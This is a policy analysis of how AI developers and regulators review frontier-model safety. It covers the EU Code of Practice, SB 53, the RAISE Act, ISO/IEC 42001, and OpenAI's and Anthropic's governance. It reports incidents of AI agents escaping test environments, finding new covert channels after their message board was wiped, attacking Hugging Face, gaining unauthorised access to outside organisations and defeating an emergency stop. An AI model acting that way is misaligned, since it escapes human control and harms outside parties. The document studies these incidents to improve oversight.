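The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but does not explain in detail how. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to provide that detail. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

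Signatories must write a safety framework and assess it within 12 months of putting a model on the market. They must assess it sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or their adherence to it. One example is a serious incident or near miss, involving their own model or a similar one from another company, that suggests their model's risks are no longer acceptable.

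The assessment has two parts. For adequacy, the developer asks whether the framework's processes and safeguards are appropriate for the risks of its models. It must consider how it develops and sells the models now and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months. Looking ahead is sensible because next year's models may have abilities that current tests were not designed to find.

To assess its adherence to the framework, the developer must list each departure since the last assessment and give the reasons. It must also identify what it needs to do to keep following the framework, and make a remediation plan if it risks falling short again.

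ISO 9001 requires managers to judge whether their quality management system is suitable, adequate and effective. The Code's adequacy test roughly covers the first two but does not treat effectiveness as a separate criterion. A developer could conclude that its misuse filters are the right kind of safeguard and that staff had switched them on, without checking how often the filters stopped anyone. Other parts of the Code require evidence about effectiveness for individual models, but the yearly assessment does not have to bring that evidence together.

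After an assessment, the developer must make any appropriate updates without undue delay. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. An update counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the developer's own governance procedures require. The developer must describe this process in the framework but can choose who approves updates, so it could require a board vote or only an executive's signature.

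Within five business days of confirmation, the developer must give the unredacted new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Code does not require the developer to send the assessment that led to the update, but the developer must keep track of its key decisions on systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request.

The Code has separate requirements for release decisions. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must determine that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and write a Model Report justifying that conclusion. It must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. Each update assesses whether a particular model is still safe enough, so it is not a review of the developer's safety system.

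### Who is responsible for what

The Code divides responsibility between the two functions of a company's "management body". In its executive function, the management body sets strategy and runs the company, and in its supervisory function it monitors the executives. At an American company, these are roughly the senior executives and the board of directors. The Code describes four responsibilities:

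- *Oversight.* A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- *Ownership.* The executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, are responsible for managing it.
- *Support and monitoring.* At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the company's risk management. This person must not also run research or product development.
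- *Assurance.* Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate. An internal audit function supports this person, along with outside assurance where appropriate.

A developer may divide the work differently if this suits its structure, but one that follows the list can presume it has met this part of the Code. The management body must also oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Safety testers need computing power to run models, and they may be competing for it with the teams training the next model.

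The Code does not specify who must carry out the framework assessment or require a large developer's board to see it. It explicitly links the board to the assessment only in a concession for small and medium-sized companies, whose boards can check the arrangements themselves, "e.g. by approving the Signatory's Framework assessment". At larger companies, the board is supposed to get its assurance from auditors.

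Some companies may not have such auditors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared developers' published frameworks with the Code's responsibilities. It found board-level oversight at OpenAI and Anthropic, but at least two of the frameworks it examined did not mention internal or external audit. This is only weak evidence that those companies lacked auditors, because a company can have them without mentioning them in its framework.

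### What signing means, and how the EU enforces the rules

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The AI Act binds these companies whether or not they sign the Code. According to the European Commission, the Code creates no obligations of its own. It gives signatories a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. Other developers have to show compliance by other means. A signatory that skipped its framework assessment would not automatically have broken the law, but it would have lost its easiest way to prove compliance.

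The Commission could not enforce these obligations until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their systemic-risk duties.

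The AI Office had two specific incidents to investigate that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

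In September, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot act on these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. The Code calls for developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But if the lawyers are right, the Commission could not use the Code to cover testing, because the Code cannot extend the Act. Leaders would then have a commitment to control risks during testing, but might have no enforceable EU duty to do so.

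By late November the Commission was asking both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If a company held a proper management review after the incidents, its minutes should record those changes.

On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month.

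The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had supported a staff of 100 for the Office's AI safety unit. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about test results, among other things. A regulator with too few inspectors would find it easier to confirm that a framework assessment exists than to judge its quality.

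### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, relies mainly on publication. Large frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, must write, implement and publish a safety framework. They must review it at least once a year and update it as needed. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define this term. A developer that reviews its framework and changes nothing does not have to publish anything about the review.

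The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft, and responds to serious incidents. It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company does all this. The law does not require any particular practice, so a developer could meet this requirement by describing a board committee, an independent auditor and a named executive with the power to stop a release, or by describing only a monthly meeting of managers.

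SB 53 is more explicit than the EU's rules about developers' internal use of their models. Developers use their newest models for their own research and programming, sometimes long before release. The framework must therefore cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The public has no right to see the summaries.

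This gives leaders a reason to ask for such an assessment regularly, since the company has to send something to the state. But it assesses risk, not whether the safety system works. For example, a company could conclude in its summary that a model is unlikely to escape its controls, but not mention that the team responsible for those controls has lost half its staff.

The clearest duty involving senior leaders comes from the law's whistleblower protections. A large developer must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report concerns anonymously, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. Under California's rule, AI companies' directors should receive the concerns themselves, whereas Boeing's directors received the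 number of Speak Up reports, which was hard to interpret. The rule does not require directors to act on the concerns.

Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. A developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. For the smallest company that counts as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company with revenue of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. It is too early to know how strictly California will enforce its law, although it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in.

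Penalising companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A commitment to "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than one to "three weeks of testing by at least ten specialists". Publishing the frameworks partly remedies this, because outsiders can compare them and ask why one company's is so vague. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) called the law foundational but limited and questioned whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk.

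### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to implement, publish and follow a safety framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law is similar to California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

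The amendment replaced a definition based on computing power with the $500 million revenue threshold that California uses. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. For senior leaders, this office may be the most important difference from California's law. California lets developers decide what good governance involves, but the New York office might eventually specify it, depending on how far its power extends.

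Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Bills on frontier AI were still pending in early December 2026, so for now the binding duties in the United States come from state law.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI published in December 2023, requires top managers to review the company's AI management system at planned intervals. The agenda in clause 9.3 comes almost unchanged from ISO's common template, and runs from the status of earlier actions to opportunities for improvement. ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, adds two items to that template: whether resources are adequate and whether actions on risks were effective. ISO/IEC 42001 adds neither, so managers don't have to discuss, for example, whether they have enough safety testers. Clause 9.3 also doesn't mention dangerous capabilities or near misses, which reach the review only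 if the company includes them in its measurements.

To certify a company, an outside auditor first checks whether its documents and preparations are ready, then whether it follows its system in practice. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditor normally returns every year. For clause 9.3, the auditor looks for the same kind of evidence as under ISO 9001. The audit does not assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether the managers decided wisely.

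The company also chooses which products or activities the certificate covers. Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025, and Microsoft obtained one for Microsoft 365 Copilot later that year. Google's covers Gemini in its Workspace office software. A certificate for an office assistant reassures business customers, but it is poor evidence of how the company trains and tests its next frontier model.

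A certificate does not establish compliance with the EU's rules either. The Code's signatories may be able to rely on international standards, but only where those standards cover what the Code requires. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of the Code's risk tiers or Model Reports.

### A compliant review that misses the problem

Suppose a developer put its strongest model on the European market in March 2026. By March 2027, a team under its vice president for safety has finished the yearly framework assessment.

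The team writes an accurate assessment. On adequacy, it concludes that the risk thresholds still suit the models planned for the next 12 months. On adherence, it finds that staff finished one safety test four days late and that a Model Report was missing an appendix. The remediation plan is a better checklist. A board committee approves a slightly revised framework, the AI Office receives it within five business days, and the company publishes it in California with a justification.

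The company's records also contain three facts that the assessment leaves out:

1. Testers had a median of 15 working days per model in 2025 and only four in 2026, because releases had sped up. The framework promises "sufficient time", so nobody counted this as a lapse.
2. In nine tests, a model reached a computer outside its test environment, compared with two the year before. Engineers stopped it each time, and managers treated each case as minor.
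3. Last year the chief executive approved eight more security engineers. The company hired three.

A good management review would have considered these facts together. The five vacancies might explain why the test environments leak, and testers who have four days instead of 15 are less likely to notice the leaks. The executives could then have filled the posts, or delayed the next release until they had. ISO/IEC 42001 would have helped with the third fact, because it requires managers to consider the status of earlier actions. A review under the standard would have revealed the second only if someone had charted the escapes.

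The AI Office might not accept the developer's assessment. Signatories must interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and nine escapes seem like reasonable grounds for an earlier assessment. But the Office would first have to know about the escapes. The Code requires developers to report serious incidents within days, but mostly lets them decide whether a near miss matters enough to update a Model Report or reassess the framework. Although the Office could demand the engineers' records, nothing in the revised framework would give it a reason to do so.

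## How do OpenAI's executives and board committee review safety?

OpenAI is made up of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and a company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, which trains and sells the models. Inside the company, a panel of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks of new models and advises on safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, makes the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the charity's board oversees those decisions. OpenAI has published a fairly complete account of how these people handle a single release, but much less about how they review the safety system as a whole.

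### How OpenAI decides on a release

The procedure comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy on severe risks. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level would make existing dangers significantly worse, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

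Suppose OpenAI has a new model that might be High in cybersecurity. The model and its numbers are fictional, but the steps follow the framework, whose Appendix B explains who makes which decision:

1. Staff run automated tests of the model's hacking ability and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has reached the threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a trial by outside experts. Here it concludes that the model is High.
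3. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report, with evidence of how well they work. Testers posing as criminals got useful help in 2% of their attempts, and monitoring missed a tenth of those, so about two attempts in 1,000 would succeed unnoticed.
4. The group judges whether that is good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or suggest conditions, such as offering the model only to vetted security firms.
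5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk, in this case the two attempts in 1,000.
6. The SSC has "visibility into processes", and it can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

OpenAI's chief executive has a role close to that of aviation's accountable executive. He accepts the risk, and under Appendix B he is also responsible for resourcing the framework, so he can pay for better monitoring if two in 1,000 is too many.

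The Safety Advisory Group is less independent. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without it, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's words, "filibuster". This power would be useful if a released model proved dangerous and had to be withdrawn within the hour, but it also allows executives to release a model without waiting for the group's advice. Appendix B does not require the SSC to approve a release in advance either, although the committee has since gained stronger powers.

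On 28 September 2026, OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The delay is evidence that staff can stop a release by objecting. Beaumont does not mention the SSC, so the executives may have made the decision themselves.

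### Two yearly reviews

OpenAI has also promised two regular checks of the system behind these decisions. The first is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says it will "review and potentially update" at least once a year. The Safety Advisory Group monitors whether the framework is well designed and whether staff follow it, and can recommend longer-term investments that future models will need. The group also reviews any proposed change to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides.

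This could work well as a management review, because the person who decides also controls the money. But the framework sets no agenda for the review and does not require OpenAI to record the conclusions, follow up on earlier decisions or show the results to the SSC.

The framework is dated 15 April 2025, so the first yearly review was due by April 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer version by early December 2026. It may have carried out the review and decided to change nothing, which its promise allows. That would be surprising, because the text was already out of date. It describes the SSC as a committee of a single OpenAI board, but since October 2025 the charity and the company have had separate boards, and the committee has had powers that the framework does not mention. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety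 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The second check is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI must complete a framework assessment at least every 12 months, counted from when each set of rules took effect. The first assessment under California's law is therefore due around the end of 2026. The framework does not give a start date for the EU Code. If that date is August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began, an assessment was already due in August 2026.

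The assessment covers the framework's adequacy and, for the EU, OpenAI's adherence to it. The company's legal department oversees updates to the framework and decides which events prompt an assessment, such as new laws, more capable models, better safeguards or incidents elsewhere in the industry. Lawyers are well placed to check whether a document satisfies a regulator, but they would need a lot of help from engineers to judge whether OpenAI's test environments are secure.

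OpenAI presents "material updates" to the SSC and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. The framework does not require anyone to show them the assessment itself. If the assessment concluded that nothing important needed to change, the SSC might never see it unless its members asked. Unlike the accountable executive under the FAA's rule, the chief executive has no specific part in the assessment.

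### How the committee lost the chief executive and gained powers

The SSC was originally closer to aviation's safety review board. When OpenAI's board created it in May 2024, Altman was one of its four directors, alongside Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safety processes and safeguards and then recommend changes to the full board. This is still the clearest public example of OpenAI's leaders reviewing the whole system. Altman's membership meant that the person who controlled the budget took part in the review, but it also meant that he was helping to judge his own company's safety.

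In September 2024, after that review, OpenAI made the SSC an independent oversight committee. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI committed to briefing the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee could delay a release. Independence is appropriate for a board committee, but without the chief executive the committee could no longer serve as a management review. OpenAI has not said which meeting of executives replaced it in that role.

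The committee's present powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change in return for commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, counts 20 of them. Its September report, by staff of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and of Encode AI, sets out the terms that affect the committee:

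- The SSC remains part of the charity's board and oversees the company's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models.
- It can require the company to reduce risks, and can halt a release.
- Its chair sits only on the charity's board but may observe meetings of the company's board.
- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
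- The company must give the charity the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

The first of these terms, "processes and practices", is the broadest. It would include the testing, monitoring and incident response that every release depends on, so the committee seems to have the authority to review the whole system or to order executives to do so. But the contract that gives the SSC its right of approval is not public, and OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether the committee must approve restarting a risky test on an unreleased model.

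Paul Christiano joined the charity's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. He helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback while working at OpenAI, and left in 2021 to found an AI alignment research centre. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He also wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

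The committee is hard to judge in that way because so little of its work is public. The best evidence is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman by Elon Musk, one of the company's founders. According to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, Kolter said that "two times" the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that it had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

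This court testimony makes it unlikely that the committee is purely ceremonial. But Kolter told the coalition little about which models the committee delayed, or why. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked for delays only when they would cause the company little difficulty. All of these cases concern releases, and none shows the committee checking, for example, whether the company had fixed the problems behind earlier delays.

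### Nine weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The most serious known failure at OpenAI, its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, happened during testing, before any decision about release. Not For Private Gain pieced together the following sequence from OpenAI's reports, press coverage and a conference talk:

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | Known response |
| --- | --- | --- |
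| 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated begin exchanging messages | A team notices during May but does not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | They advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server | OpenAI repairs it, which also wipes the agents' message board |
| 7 July | The agents find another way to communicate | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations |
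| A weekend in July | About 700 agents take part in an attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI does not realise for about a week that its models are responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI traces it to its own models |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Staff therefore had some warning roughly nine weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and a much more specific warning roughly three weeks before. Each warning is easier to interpret in hindsight, and a large developer must see a lot of odd behaviour that turns out not to matter. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then staff had evidence from May, late June and the crash. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

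Nobody has said publicly who accepted the risk of continuing on 27 June or of resuming on 7 July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive the final say on residual risk, but its detailed steps are mostly about deployment. It does have a "fast-track" that lets the Safety Advisory Group handle a rapidly developing risk and coordinate an immediate response with the chief executive. It is unknown whether anyone used it.

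It is also unknown whether the SSC learned of the first escapes in May or June, or only after the attack. Investigators of the Texas City explosion had the same difficulty with BP's directors. If the SSC knew in June and let the tests continue, it misjudged the danger and may need more technical expertise. If it first heard in mid-July, the company had failed to tell it, and needs a rule about what managers must report and how quickly.

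OpenAI has not published such a rule. Its Frontier Governance Framework says that staff investigating a possible safety incident notify the "appropriate internal teams", and that the company may hold a retrospective "if needed". The framework does not mention the SSC in that process. The internal response plan may be more specific. By comparison, Boeing's managers normally had 24 hours to tell directors about a significant incident.

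OpenAI has been open about some of its mistakes. It called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that it had not been running its software for monitoring models' written reasoning on these evaluations. On 26 August it published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the agents' behavior. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation. That is an appropriate role for the committee, but if its members had known about the earlier escapes, they would be overseeing an inquiry into events in which they played a part. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 10 September, according to a Chinese news report, CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

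### Two pauses in training

OpenAI has stopped some of its most advanced work twice since the attack. It announced the first pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the tighter safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI began requiring its strictest security for work on Astra, and a significant number of training and testing jobs had to wait until they met the new standard. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

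Many of these changes resemble the results of a good management review. OpenAI's leaders looked at a failure, changed the controls and committed resources to measures including new monitoring, which Constantin reported would add about 20% to the computing required. They also stopped work while the risk was unacceptable, as aviation inspectors would want. However, an attack on another company seems to have prompted the review, rather than a yearly schedule.

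A second failure occurred on 20 September, 23 days after the restart and with the new controls in place. An internal research model got out of a restricted training environment, and the company's emergency stop failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The public learned of this around 25 September, shortly after the company disclosed separate incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites.

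*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. The pause ended on 1 October. In its statement, OpenAI did not say who had to be confident or whether the SSC had to agree. Confidence is a weak test for restarting, because outsiders cannot check it and insiders under commercial pressure may reach it too early. OpenAI could have set a stronger condition, such as requiring staff to stop every running job within a minute in each of ten unannounced drills before training resumed.

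### Safety cases and new review stages

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and the nuclear industry use safety cases, but OpenAI described them as an aspiration and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

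OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to the public. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

The new stages fill an important gap, because the old procedure concentrated on release and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not yet been released. Leaders can also measure whether stops meet the 35-second limit. They could ask every quarter how many took longer and why.

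But a safety case is an argument about one model or one training run, so it has much the same limits as a release decision. Ten teams could each write a convincing case that relies on the same emergency stop. Someone still has to review all ten cases together to see how much depends on that stop, and check whether it has failed before. OpenAI has said that it is working on a framework for these practices. That framework would be a natural place to assign this review to a named executive and set a date for it.

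### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Not For Private Gain had argued in September that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, relying mainly on OpenAI's disclosures. These are allegations, and the case had barely begun by early December.

The case may reveal more about the SSC than OpenAI has. California may seek internal documents about the warnings in May, June and July, similar to those in the Boeing lawsuits. If it does, the SSC's minutes could show when the committee first heard about the escapes and what it asked the company to do.

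### The critics' case and OpenAI's replies

In September the coalition complained that Kolter was the only director on the charity's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. Christiano was appointed after the coalition wrote its report, and he appears to meet this requirement, since his statement mentions only the charity's board.

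The two boards still overlap heavily. With Christiano, the charity had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. The coalition counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of them, D'Angelo, who was on the SSC in September 2024, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and the agreements bar them from considering shareholders' interests in safety decisions. Overlap also has an advantage, because a director who sees the company's budget may notice if it underfunds safety work, though that director would also have approved the budget.

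Not For Private Gain also doubts that the SSC has enough help. Its members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the charity employs anyone to oversee the company. The charity had hired people to make grants but still had no chief executive in September. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any oversight staff since. The agreement under which the company provides support is not public, so the committee may have help that outsiders cannot see. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside research groups assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

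At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the charity and the company, described the charity as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition saw this as a sign that OpenAI does not take the charity's oversight seriously. That is a lot to infer from an answer about research staff, and an airline's directors do not run its SMS either. But directors who meet a few times a month at most would struggle to check thousands of AI agents' test results without staff who work for them rather than for the executives.

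The criticism that the framework is overdue is stronger now than in September. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It also says OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI released Astra within days, and three months later the updated framework had apparently still not appeared.

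OpenAI can reply that it specified safeguards for Astra, such as isolated test environments and stricter monitoring, and paused work until they were ready. The framework does not explicitly require safeguards to be written into the document itself. But OpenAI wrote the standard for Astra and judged the model against it in the same few weeks, whereas a standard is written in advance so that a company cannot adjust it to fit a model it is preparing to release.

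Not For Private Gain also calls the Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the promise to halt development of Critical models, says only that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, and applies mostly to models that the company has released. When OpenAI announced it in May, before this criticism, the company wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework is broader in some ways. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it counts an incident that kills more than 50 people as severe, where the older one starts at thousands. The main concern is enforcement, because California can fine a company for breaking the framework it adopted under the state's law, but OpenAI's strictest promises are in the Preparedness Framework.

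In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks, and the SSC relied on its information. OpenAI denied the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Their open letter to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal a month earlier. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and the third had helped to lead the work on safety cases. They deny being the source of a leak to the press. They have an interest in presenting their case favourably, and their letter cannot show how many colleagues feel as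 they do. The SSC could find out with an anonymous survey of the safety staff, run by someone who does not report to Altman.

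## How do Anthropic's executives, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust review safety?

Anthropic reviews the safety of its models mainly through a Risk Report, a long document on catastrophic risks that it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive it afterwards. The Trust has some powers over these reports, but it is better known for choosing most of Anthropic's directors.

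### How the Trust chooses directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public mission against shareholders' profits. When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said the law does not make directors accountable to the public for how they strike this balance. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, are meant to provide that accountability.

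Their power comes from a special class of shares, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives the current terms:

| Class of stock | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing directors for a majority of the board's authorised seats |
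| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Ordinary shareholders, including the public | General matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer. Anthropic designed the Trust for five people with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. It has announced the appointments of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has a background in law and international affairs, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined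 in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became a director. By early October, loops found, they had lost that majority because one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. The board then had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Anthropic's chief executive breaking any tie.

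Anthropic went public in November and expected its share sales to raise about $117 billion after costs, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The rule on ties may have changed then. But in the filing, Anthropic promises the Trust a majority of the authorised seats rather than of the serving directors, so an empty seat can still leave the Trust's appointees without a majority.

### Why electing directors is different from reviewing safety

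The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to elect directors is not a way to find and fix specific safety problems. Suppose the software that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents misses one dangerous action in ten. People reviewing safety would want to find this out, ask why, and get someone to fix it by a certain date. The trustees could replace directors who ignored the problem, but only if they heard about it, and replacing directors is a slow way to get monitoring software fixed.

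The Trust's role in safety comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary frontier safety framework. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Under the policy, the Trust receives information and has a few specific powers, but unlike OpenAI's SSC, it has no general power to stop a release.

### One Risk Report from start to finish

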